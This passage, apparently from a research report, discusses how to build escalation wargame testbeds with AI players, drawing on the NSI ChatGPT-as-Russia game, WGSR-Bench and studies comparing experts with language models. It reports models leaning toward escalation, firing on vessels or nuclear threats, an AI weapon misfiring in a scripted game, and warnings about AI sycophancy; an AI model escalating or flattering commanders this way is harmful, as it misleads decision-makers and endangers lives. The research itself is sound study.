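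### Leaders, organisations and machines

"Red" can mean a foreign leadership, a foreign military organisation or the machines it has deployed. All three are involved in the strait. The government doesn't want a war, the navy and the spy service are acting for unrelated reasons, and an air defence system fired without anyone's approval.

Researchers need different evidence to represent an adversary's leaders, organisations and machines. Speeches and past crises can reveal something about a leader, and exercises and manuals can reveal something about an organisation. To know what a machine will do, researchers need its software, its settings or a record of its behaviour.

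Ukraine's Spider Web raid shows how little knowledge of a country's leaders and military staff reveals about its machines. According to the Atlantic Council, Russian jamming cut the drones off from satellite navigation and communications, and "backup AI targeting" took over. Wan gives AI a smaller part in the raid. If the Atlantic Council is right, jamming made these drones more independent. Even perfect knowledge of Ukraine's president and general staff would not have been enough to predict that effect, which in a testbed would be a strong link between the electronic and kinetic domains.

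China shows how an organisation and its leadership can diverge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army. The number of articles asserting that human commanders keep final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping has removed five of the six members he appointed in 2022 to the commission that runs the armed forces, including the last two with substantial operational experience.

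Lim infers that Xi hopes machines will compensate for officers he doesn't trust. That may be wrong, but either way, a red side built from PLA Daily would represent the PLA's declared policy rather than Xi himself, and it would contain nothing about when a particular missile battery fires.

Conversely, an exact copy of Red's air defence would reproduce the shots at 02:13 but would not help predict how Red's president would react to a sunk ship. A testbed should therefore model the three separately, and its builders should state the evidence for each.

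### An AI Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI) had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. NSI wanted to find out whether an AI could be a credible adversary, not to test the attachés.

In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors near Svalbard, inside the zone where Norway controls economic activity. NATO has to decide whether the platform is civilian, commercial or a military encroachment. The game had five turns, each covering about a day according to the report's appendix, although the main text gives one day for the whole game. Both sides moved at once in the opening turn. In each later turn, the attachés had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority, and if they failed, countries could still act alone. ChatGPT received the same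 scenario information and replied with a single package of Russian actions. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

NSI used an off-the-shelf model, ChatGPT 4.0, so the prompt had to supply most of the player's Russian characteristics. It assigned weights to several institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime. During play, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if diplomatic backlash grew. The scoring also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

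When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia, played by ChatGPT, sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some of the attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument.

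The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found ChatGPT's play coherent and its ambiguity and deniability realistic, but they also thought it was too rational. ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat, approached a foreign leader privately or did anything disproportionate. One expert called it logical and measured, qualities "not always linked to the Kremlin", and another compared Russia's real approach to a repeated game of chicken. ChatGPT's Russia also operated smoothly, whereas the experts described an organisation with supply bottlenecks, corruption and information that gets distorted as it moves up the hierarchy.

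NSI traces much of this to its own prompt, which modelled Russia as an institution rather than a regime. The prompt gave Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe his tolerance for risk or what might provoke him. It also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which may have made the player less aggressive in covert action. The experts were therefore judging a model of an organisation partly as a model of a leader. The game did not model Russia's AI systems.

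### How the penalty produced restraint

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT values sending the coast guard to block the Norwegian boarding party at 5 and rates the three risks at 3, 1 and 2. The penalty is the average risk, 2, so the option scores 3. ChatGPT values a nuclear threat at 8 but rates its risks at 9, 8 and 4. The penalty is then 7 and the threat scores only 1, so ChatGPT chooses to send the coast guard.

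The nuclear threat scores higher both without the penalty (8 to 5) and with half the penalty (4.5 to 4). A single setting in the prompt can therefore determine whether Russia makes nuclear threats. NSI agrees that the penalty rewarded caution, and adds that language models tend to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers even without it. The game ran only once, with the penalty always on, so its results don't show how much each factor mattered. Replaying the same turns with the penalty removed, halved and doubled would be an easy way to find out.

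NSI found that adjusting the weights made no meaningful difference to behaviour, probably because the changes were too small. Adding 0.1 to one ministry's weight seldom changes which option ranks first. Participants thought Russia kept up steady pressure whatever NATO did. NSI suggests much larger shifts for future games, such as a sharp rise in risk tolerance after a humiliation.

### Why expert approval is weak evidence

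Experts who judge whether red is plausible compare its behavior with what they expect of the country it represents. They will tend to rate typical behavior as plausible, but escalation often begins with atypical behavior. Many Russia specialists thought a full invasion of Ukraine unlikely until it happened in February 2022. They might well have marked a red player down as unrealistic for launching that invasion in a wargame a year earlier.

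The reviewers also knew that they were judging an AI, and had nothing to compare it with. A better test would give them unlabelled transcripts from ChatGPT, from human experts playing Russia and from ChatGPT with different weights. If the reviewers couldn't tell these apart, or preferred the wrong one, their approval of any one would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

Tuning the model to satisfy experts further weakens the evidence. If NSI adds a trigger for humiliation because experts consider it important, the same experts will probably find the next game more realistic, whether or not they are right about Russia. NSI says that such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate, and that expert judgement was a substitute for real Russian players.

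Some of the realism was accidental. Participants said the speed of Russia's replies kept them under pressure, but the replies came at ChatGPT's speed, not the Russian government's.

Reviewers are much better at catching factual mistakes. ChatGPT based a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform on a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. ChatGPT also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, although Russia doesn't sell it any.

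### Other ways to get red wrong

Most of what determines how a military AI behaves is secret, including the model, its training data and its rules of engagement. A public model with the same name may be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *IFPV* (2026), a study from Zhengzhou University in China, Huang, Hu and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on records from a combat simulator to predict where units would move. Its average error was 0.18, compared with 6.05 for Qwen3-32B, a larger model without that training. Someone who tested only the public Qwen would have greatly underestimated the trained one. Rules of engagement matter just as much. Blue's drones are safe twenty kilometres from Red's air defence if it may fire only within ten kilometres, but not if the limit is twenty-five.

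Mirror-imaging means designing Red to reason as one's own side does. A designer from a military that expects officers to question a machine's advice will probably make Red's officers question it too. But according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. A military that buys a system for this reason might want its officers to follow its advice. That is a guess, but so is assuming that Red's officers would question the advice, and designers who mirror-image don't realise they are guessing.

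Role prompts can produce stereotypes. Jensen and colleagues' models recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often for North Korea than for the United States, perhaps partly because of North Korea's reputation. Adding detail may not help. Payne describes an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents in a US-China crisis. Researchers can test for stereotypes by giving a model the same description of a cautious leader under the real country's name and then under an invented one. If the model plays differently, it is responding to the name.

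Using the same model on both sides creates a different distortion. In each of Drinkall's simulations, one language model ran all six nations. Two copies of a model may interpret each other's signals more accurately than real enemies would, which hides inadvertent escalation. Or they may share a tendency to interpret moves as hostile, which exaggerates it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that conversations between copies of a model settle into patterns specific to that model. In its examples, Gemini drifted into mutual validation and Nemotron into repeated slogans. Two copies of Gemini might settle the crisis in the strait while two copies of Nemotron turned it into a stand-off, and both results would mostly reflect the model used rather than Red and Blue. To avoid a similar ambiguity, Huang and colleagues left out the results in which the model GLM-5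 would have tested its own plans.

Software updates can make a red model out of date before anyone publishes the results. Many of the Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues studied allowed only three to six months for delivery, and NSI's report came out seven months after its game. If an update in those seven months extended the air defence's firing range from fifteen kilometres to twenty-five, every run with drones at twenty kilometres would no longer match the real weapon. Researchers should record the version and date of each component of the red model, and say how long they expect the results to stay valid.

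A real opponent can also adapt and deceive. Suppose Red learns how Blue's software reacts when a radar goes dark during a network intrusion. Red could avoid that combination, or create it on purpose so that Blue's reaction makes Blue look like the aggressor. It could also leave its air defence in manual mode whenever Blue is watching, so that Blue models the wrong behaviour. A fixed script can't do any of this, and Huang and colleagues complain that testing a plan against scripted opponents can turn into one-sided target practice.

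Finally, there is no public record of a crisis in which AI acted for both sides, so researchers cannot check red against history the way they can check a model of Soviet decisions in 1962 against the archives. Even if red reproduced every naval incident of the past fifty years, that would only show that it can imitate human captains. The Spider Web drones provide some evidence of how one machine responds to jamming, but evidence of this kind can validate only parts of red.

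### What public sources reveal about China and Russia

Chinese procurement records are the richest public source. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. One asked for a system that could control more than eighty aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to predict political tension and social unrest from news, social media and business data. Such software could affect escalation because it might classify a speech that a Blue minister meant for voters as a signal to Red.

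These are requests, though, and the PLA may never have received or deployed the systems. Most involved small sums, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers couldn't see classified requests, which probably cover the most sensitive rules and weapons.

The PLA is also adopting commercial language models. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents within six months containing requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. In an investigation reprinted in BusinessWorld, Reuters found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen tenders but could not verify all those that Jamestown had seen. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills,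 US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a short summary of a US congressional report from November 2026, says that the PLA uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training.

It is unclear from this which model is advising a Chinese commander. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thinks the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI, among others, in its intelligence work. It also describes a patent application for a separate military model trained on both secret intelligence and open sources.

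The speed of an adversary's AI is just as uncertain. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter chinatechnosphere, says that a PLA command centre used a language model to cut the time from threat assessment to damage assessment to eight seconds. This looks like a vendor's claim. A red staff that takes three minutes is far too slow if the claim is true, but cutting its time to eight seconds would make it far too fast if the claim is marketing.

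Chinese training reports show more of how units might behave. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026), a PLA Daily report, describes a Rocket Force brigade training against an AI-run opponent. (Chinese exercises call their own side red and the opponent blue.) An unidentified aircraft approaches the brigade's position. The commander raises the alert and the jamming team tries to cut the aircraft's link, but the control team rules that the jamming has failed. A crew then tracks the aircraft with a weapon as it closes to within a kilometre.

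This is a rare public description of a move from the electronic to the kinetic domain, and in it people give the orders. But it is a newspaper's account of a successful exercise, and it doesn't show whether the brigade would wait for a commander in a real crisis or what it would do if its communications failed.

Official writing on AI and command is mixed. PLA Daily insists that commanders decide, but a major general who heads the army's engineering university has called for AI to automate decisions in real time, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian news report. In June 2026, PLA Daily also warned that AI tends to tell users what they want to hear, which could reinforce choices commanders have already made. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*,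 reports that the article named wargaming among the activities at risk. So at least some people in the organisation see the danger. As Lim points out, PLA Daily's articles are evidence of the institution's public commitments, not of officers' private beliefs.

#### WGSR-Bench

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests how well language models handle wargames. Its 1,208 questions cover assessing the battlefield, understanding the opponent and making plans. They come from a database of more than 400,000 games on MiaoSuan, a platform that tens of thousands of people and over 1,000 AI agents have used.

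The part about opponents has two tasks. In the first, the player sees some of an opponent's moves and infers whether the opponent seeks or avoids risk and whether it prefers quick or distant rewards. In the second, the player is told these preferences and predicts the next move. Professional human players scored 85.7 overall and ordinary players 77.9. DeepSeek R1, the best of three Chinese models, scored 49.1.

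The models did worst at predicting moves from an opponent's attitude to risk. They scored 31 to 35 for risk-seeking opponents and slightly lower, 22 to 33, for cautious ones, so the weakness does not seem specific to risk-takers, although Yin and colleagues emphasise that case. In a testbed, an AI playing Red may be told that Blue is cautious and still fail to use that information.

In the planning part, GPT-4.1 scored 60.0, compared with 45.0 for average players and 92.3 for elite players. A language model from the Qwen 2.5 VL family graded the answers, although Qwen 2.5 VL was also one of the models tested. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

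WGSR-Bench shows that Chinese researchers have a very large record of human and AI play, and that they treat understanding an opponent as a separate skill. It doesn't show whether the PLA uses these models or how the PLA would fight. Its questions are about winning battles that have already started, so they reveal almost nothing about when a Chinese commander or AI system would start one.

#### Russia

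The experts in the Arctic game provided evidence about Russia's leadership and organisation, but a testbed also has to represent Russia's machines. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a reposted magazine article, mentions evidence that Russia still maintains Perimeter, a Cold War "dead hand" system for nuclear retaliation. A testbed would need to specify who can switch Perimeter on and what it would classify as an attack, neither of which can be inferred from its existence alone.

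### Chinese models as stand-ins

Anyone can download many leading Chinese models. Researchers can keep a fixed version of these models, run it offline and train it further, which is difficult or impossible with a model that runs only on a company's servers. PLA documents name DeepSeek and Qwen, so these models look like obvious stand-ins for Red's AI.

A developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict a model's views. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. DeepSeek supported 37.8% of them, while China supported 84.8% of those it voted on. On a scale built from the voting records, DeepSeek's position since 2001 was closest to France's among the permanent members of the Security Council.

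There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. DeepSeek opposed resolutions more often than it supported them, so the result may partly reflect a tendency to answer no. The models were also instructed not to assume that they represented any country, and DeepSeek might vote much more like China if asked to play China.

Giving a model a role doesn't necessarily solve the problem, though. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) had models predict how people had answered surveys. On Chinese respondents' views of capitalism, DeepSeek-V3 was right 36% of the time and Qwen2.5 54%. On Americans' views of abortion, DeepSeek-V3 was right 53% of the time. The researchers dropped DeepSeek-R1 from most of the analysis because it gave so many invalid answers, which they suspect were partly due to content filters. A stand-in with such filters might refuse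 to play a crisis over a politically sensitive territory.

Small changes in a prompt can also shift a model's leanings. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), models judged policies that carried endorsements from different countries. When the prompt also asked for a short justification, DeepSeek marked down policies endorsed by China or Russia much more sharply. This is awkward for testbeds, which usually ask players for their reasons.

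In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play a crisis over Greenland, and they report that the Chinese models weighed power differently from the Western ones. This evidence seems more direct, but it can't show how Chinese models play in Chinese, which is presumably how the PLA would use them. Of the 3,615 games in the archive, 1,160 appear to come from a mock program instead of real models, another 270 are uncertain, and none of the games played in Chinese is confirmed as real. Adl and Williams disclose this and base their main conclusions on the English games.

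A downloadable model is most useful as a stand-in for an advisory tool that Red's staff has built on that same model. Even then, researchers should try several prompts, both sides' languages and some further training. The model is a poor substitute for Red's president, and it can't represent Red's air defence, which follows its own rules and probably doesn't use a language model.

### Testing across several reds

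Since researchers can't be sure that a red AI represents the adversary correctly, they should build several that differ in the traits they are unsure about. The choice of red can greatly change a test's results. Huang and colleagues tested plans written by Qwen3-Max-Thinking against three different opponents in the easier of two settings. The plans succeeded 67% of the time when GLM-5 controlled the opponent, 7% against the simplest opponent and 4% against the specially trained Qwen. A team that had tested only against GLM-5 would have thought the plans were good. The exact size of the gap is unreliable, however, because the GLM-5 figures are all multiples of one third, which suggests that there may have been only three runs.

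The range of simulated adversaries should cover different leaders, organisations and machine settings. Using four language models with the same prompt adds little variety, because the models were trained on similar text and may give similar responses for that reason.

Researchers should then keep only the conclusions that hold for every version of Red in the range, and look for a new version that would overturn them. A small change can be enough. In League and Dawson's work, adding one objective for Red turned a peaceful game nuclear. Researchers can automate the search, for example by training an agent to choose Red's settings and rewarding it whenever Blue's preferred rule leads to escalation.

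Such a search will nearly always succeed, because a sufficiently strange opponent can defeat any rule. Researchers therefore have to limit the search first, based on what they know of Red's equipment and past behaviour. They can then ask experts whether the opponent it finds is possible. That is easier to answer than whether Red would behave that way, because it depends less on the experts' ability to predict.

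### Four reds and two rules

Researchers compare the navy's two drone rules by running each one 500 times against each of four red AIs. The invented results below show how often either side destroys a ship or an aircraft.

| Red model | Drones approach to 20 km | Drones stop at 40 km |
|---|---|---|
| Navy in which an officer approves every shot | 4% | 2% |
| Air defence that fires automatically within 25 km | 38% | 6% |
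| Language model playing the naval staff | 15% | 9% |
| Navy that knows Blue's rule and exploits gaps | 12% | 21% |

If all four reds are equally likely, the forty-kilometre rule does better on average, with 9.5% against about 17%, but nobody knows whether they are. The rule also fails against the last red, a navy that moves its convoy towards Blue's coast when the drones stay far away. Hours later, a shore battery opens fire. With the officer-controlled navy, the gap between 4% and 2% could be due to chance.

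So the researchers can't report that the forty-kilometre rule is safer, but they may be able to report something narrower. Suppose they count only aircraft lost in the first five minutes, and the rule does better against all four reds, because the convoy needs hours to reach the coast. They can then conclude that stopping at forty kilometres reduces rapid escalation, although whether it encourages slower escalation depends on Red.

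They can also calculate how likely the last red must be for the twenty-kilometre rule to be the better choice overall. If the other three reds are equally likely, the threshold is about 60%. If Blue learns that Red's air defence can't fire without an officer's approval, the second red drops out and the threshold falls to about 31%. Intelligence about the air defence's settings is therefore valuable, because it could change the decision.

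Next, the researchers vary how often the last red exploits a gap. Suppose the forty-kilometre rule leads to losses in 5% of runs when red's convoy never moves towards the coast, and the twenty-kilometre rule leads to losses in 12% whether or not the convoy moves. The forty-kilometre rule is then worse only if the convoy moves on more than about 44% of nights. Blue's navy may already have patrol records of how often this has happened.

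The researchers should publish a list of such unknowns with the results:

| What Blue doesn't know | What would help | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the air defence can fire without approval | Technical intelligence about its settings | If it can't, the case for forty kilometres is much weaker |
| Whether convoys exploit gaps | Records of past patrols | Below about 44% of nights, forty kilometres is the better rule against this red |
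| What advises the naval staff, and how fast | Procurement records and observed reaction times | The figures for the language-model red may change |

Blue shouldn't try to answer the question about the air defence by flying closer. The patrol records also need careful interpretation, since Red may have held its convoys back because it knew Blue was watching. Each answer should be dated so that the researchers know which runs to repeat when Red updates its software.

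## Adding human players and human-AI teams

A testbed needs human players only where the real system has a person who approves, delays or overrides what the machines do, because that person changes how fast and how strongly a side responds. In the strait scenario, a person would play the duty officer, who at 02:14 has three minutes to decide on a strike. Nobody approves the disabling of the server at 02:11, so adding a player there would make the testbed less realistic.

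### Approving, vetoing and setting rules

A person can approve each act (often called being "in the loop"), supervise with a veto ("on the loop"), or set the rules beforehand. The duty officer approves each act. Someone watching Blue's network defence who could stop it would hold a veto. The officers who wrote the drones' standing orders set the rules, perhaps years earlier, and were probably not watching at 02:12.

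Approval and veto differ mostly in what happens when the person doesn't answer in time. Suppose an officer agrees with the machine's recommendation 60% of the time under either arrangement. The table shows how often the action goes ahead.

| Arrangement | Officer answers in time in 70% of cases | Officer answers in time in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens without approval | 42% | 6% |
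| The act goes ahead unless vetoed | 72% | 96% |

The same officer with the same judgement produces almost opposite results when time is short, so a testbed should record missed deadlines separately from refusals.

People who set rules beforehand are easy to include because they don't have to be present for each run. Twenty officers could each write standing orders for the drones, and the researchers could then run each set 500 times.

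The amount of control a person has over a machine can change during a crisis. Red's navy stopped approving each engagement when it put the air defence into automatic mode. Jamming can have the same effect on a remotely operated drone if it cuts the link and the drone then acts alone. Operators have a poor view even when the link works, as Breaking Defense notes in describing a Stanford game in which the United States and China both deploy large unmanned forces in the South China Sea. The testbed has to specify whether each machine stops, carries on with its last orders, or selects its own actions when it loses contact with its operator.

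Players may also change their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, as they did in a wargame reported in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), led by Yuna Wong. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a similar idea from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a machine programmed to fire on any ship that crossed the line. Such a threat might be more believable than a human one, but only if the other side knows about the setting, which it cannot see from outside. The control team therefore has to decide whether and how Red can find out that Blue has switched to automatic.

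In the RAND game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This supports the flash-war hypothesis more directly than an analogy with stock markets does, because people were in charge and still lost control of the pace. But RAND calls the report exploratory, and one game can show only that speed can cause escalation, not how often it does. The report also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A testbed could check this by having Red's convoy turn away and comparing how long human and AI players take to respond.

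### Time pressure, fatigue and trust

Players can read in a briefing that they are short of time without feeling rushed. The players' briefing in the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023) describes overtasked crews and defences that people can't operate fast enough. Keating, a Vox journalist who played a version of this game in autumn 2025, sat in a comfortable conference room with coffee and bagels. That setting is reasonable for studying what a government's advisers would recommend over several days, but researchers would learn very little from it about how a duty officer would act under time pressure.

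To study an officer who has three minutes to respond to an AI system's recommendation, researchers have to run the simulation in real time for the full three minutes. They can skip the quiet periods between decisions. The officer should have a visible clock and other work to do, such as answering a call from a port, and should know what will happen if time runs out. Researchers can then change the time limit to thirty seconds or ten minutes and keep everything else the same.

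Fatigue is harder to produce. The most convincing way is to hold the session at two in the morning, after a normal working day, and make the first few hours uneventful. The same officers should also play when rested, with half of them doing the rested session first, so that what they learn in one session is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of sleep.

People's trust in a machine probably comes more from using it than from being told how accurate it is. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) told some teams of national security experts that an AI weapon was accurate and others that it was less so. They found that neither this nor the crew's level of training significantly affected what the teams recommended. Perhaps the experts didn't think these facts mattered, but they might also have reacted differently after watching the weapon make mistakes.

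Researchers can measure trust by comparing how often an officer approves the machine's correct recommendations with how often the officer approves its wrong ones. An officer who approves 90% of the correct ones and 85% of the wrong ones adds delay but hardly any protection. Wrong recommendations are hard to collect if the machine is usually right. At 95% accuracy, a session of forty recommendations contains two mistakes on average, so researchers need about fifty officers, each playing one session, to observe a hundred mistakes. Making the machine wrong half the time would be quicker, but the officers would soon stop trusting it, and the results wouldn't show how much they trust a machine that is right 95% of the time.

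### People with cyber weapons in a nuclear crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) is the largest human study of a link between domains. In it, 580 players in 115 teams played a game at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear power. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Both scenarios together took about three hours.

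The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons. The second learned that the enemy had the same weapon to use against them. The third had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

Only teams that had the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, and only in the second scenario. Many theorists had expected the vulnerable teams to be the dangerous ones, because a government that might lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that had both the weapon and the vulnerability. If the four groups were about equal in size, that is roughly six teams and three teams. The gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance, but the gap between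 teams with the weapon and teams without it is less likely to be.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to overconfidence. Players received the same warnings of uncertainty about the weapon and the vulnerability, yet they tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. Players most often said they used the weapon to limit the enemy's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the second scenario, over 80% of the teams that had the weapon used it, and just over 30% of the teams without it wrote it into their plans anyway.

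The cyber weapon also encouraged physical attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with attacks in other domains, and only four planned to attack without it. This is evidence that cross-domain coupling can occur within a side's own plans as well as in its replies to the enemy. A testbed that measures coupling only with a matrix of replies would miss the coupling within plans.

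Vulnerability also led some teams to delegate launch authority, a less obvious effect that matters more for automation. These teams feared losing contact with their nuclear forces, so they gave the authority to lower commanders or to machines. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on its command system. The team gave this order to make itself safer, but it meant that a cyber attack could trigger nuclear war.

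Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistic because they wanted a worst case. They say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with few backups. Schneider (2026) argues that central nodes make a network efficient but create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental use. A testbed could compare one central headquarters with several connected ones, keeping the players and the crisis the same.

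#### Responding to a cyber attack

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in survey experiments in 2019 that Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyber attack than after a physical attack with comparable effects. The respondents therefore weren't judging attacks purely by their effects, which is how Manzo thought governments should judge them. An AI player that scores every attack by the damage it does may answer cyber attacks with force more readily than people would. But a cabinet in a crisis may not show the same restraint as members of the public answering a survey, and the team that threatened nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack shows that this restraint isn't universal.

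The CSIS games on AI and deterrence add some evidence about how players choose between domains. When players attacked the rival's military network, those who knew the rival's AI capabilities leaned towards disrupting its decision-making, to slow the crisis down. Those who didn't know leaned towards attacking its weapons. They discussed cyber attacks but preferred a physical strike because it was quick and visible. Some also worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving worse advice.

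These differences in targeting were not statistically significant. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together before answering, so their answers were not independent, and the 29 players provide less evidence than 29 people answering separately would. It is still worth testing whether a cyber attack meant to slow the other side down could make its machines more dangerous.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

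Lamparth and colleagues used what appears to be the same Hoover game to compare 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three language models. In the game, Chinese militia boats are crowding a US carrier group near Taiwan. The group's commander wants to switch on a new AI system that coordinates all the ships' defences. According to the Hoover briefing, the system fights 25–30% more effectively if it doesn't wait for a person. The players advise the president, whose priorities are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

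In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams then respond to a China that wants either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Across both moves, they choose from 21 actions.

Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts and then gave the team's decision. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each set-up. They found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the human teams in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. This test is easy to pass with only 48 human teams. If half of them chose an action, a model could choose it around 15 percentage points more or less often and still count as matching.

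All three models were more likely than people to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to use the AI weapon, though only to pick targets. After the accident, all three models were more likely than people to increase weapons production. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions but was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels, so the number of matching actions is a poor guide to whether a model is a safe substitute for people.

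The models also chose more actions, and more aggressive ones, when they wrote longer discussions before deciding. These discussions were poor. The imaginary experts made short statements and seldom disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. Describing everyone on the team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices.

Like the human teams, the models in this study responded to whether China wanted to escalate, but they failed to represent differences between the members of their own team. Payne misdescribes the study as showing that models could not represent differences between opponents.

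Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, then found that personality had a large effect, using Snow Globe, the text-based wargaming system they built at the investment firm In-Q-Tel. They simulated a dispute between two invented countries twenty times for each pairing of leaders. War broke out in one game when both leaders were doves, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks. But the hawks were told to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war, and the doves to avoid war at all costs, so the instructions gave them goals as well as temperaments. The two studies are compatible if language models follow goals much more reliably than they imitate people's characters.

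Later work hasn't settled whether models are more aggressive than people. Keating reports that Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, has found chatbots very willing to use nuclear threats in her games. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses why models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. League and Dawson's players, however, avoided war until their instructions changed. The three models Lamparth and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but the human answers haven't aged in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues have released their code and most of their data, so other researchers could put current models through the same crisis and compare them with the same 48 human teams.

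Comparing people and models in a live game is harder. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team of people playing China faced both a human US security council and an AI one, and replied to each separately. Both councils therefore had an opponent that could react, but the two crises could diverge after the first turn, so later differences between the councils might come from China's different moves.

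### Keeping a person in the loop

Keating played the Chinese side of the Hoover game, where the AI system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group in that session insisted that a person give the final order to fire and kept that position as the crisis got worse, but the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans.

The game's script requires an accident, so it can't show whether human approval would have prevented one. It does show what experienced people recommend, but they may favor caution partly because no real sailors die when players keep a person in the loop and give up the extra 25–30% in combat effectiveness.

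The nuclear teams that handed launch authority to machines seem to contradict the finding from Keating's groups. The most likely explanation is that they faced a different threat. Keating's players could gain speed by automating, but decided it wasn't worth the risk. The nuclear teams feared that the enemy would cut them off from their own weapons, in which case requiring a person's approval might prevent any retaliation. If this explanation is right, Blue would be more likely to remove its duty officer if its communications were threatened than if its deadline were shortened. A testbed could vary the communications threat and the deadline separately. This would be valuable because it would show whether cyber and electronic attacks can change how automated the kinetic side of a conflict becomes.

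### People with AI assistants

Many officers will have an AI assistant instead of, or as well as, a machine that requests approval. Snow Globe can represent both. Any seat in the game, including the referee's, can belong to a person or a language model, and a person can lead a team of AI advisers with different outlooks. People see the same text a model would receive and type their replies into a web page. Models take turns to avoid overloading the computer, but people answer simultaneously, which saves waiting. An escalation testbed would also need to assign each answer its own time in the scenario.

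*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* describes an April 2025 exercise by the CIA and In-Q-Tel in which six people worked together on a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The players chose from six assistant personalities, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist. They used the assistants to understand the scenario, look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

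In a survey afterwards, the players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered, and all agreed that it "seemed accurate". Two of the six players seem not to have responded, because four whole-number answers can produce an average of 4.25 and a share of three-quarters, but six can't. The "seemed accurate" result measures the players' trust in the assistant rather than its accuracy, particularly in a game about countries with fictional names.

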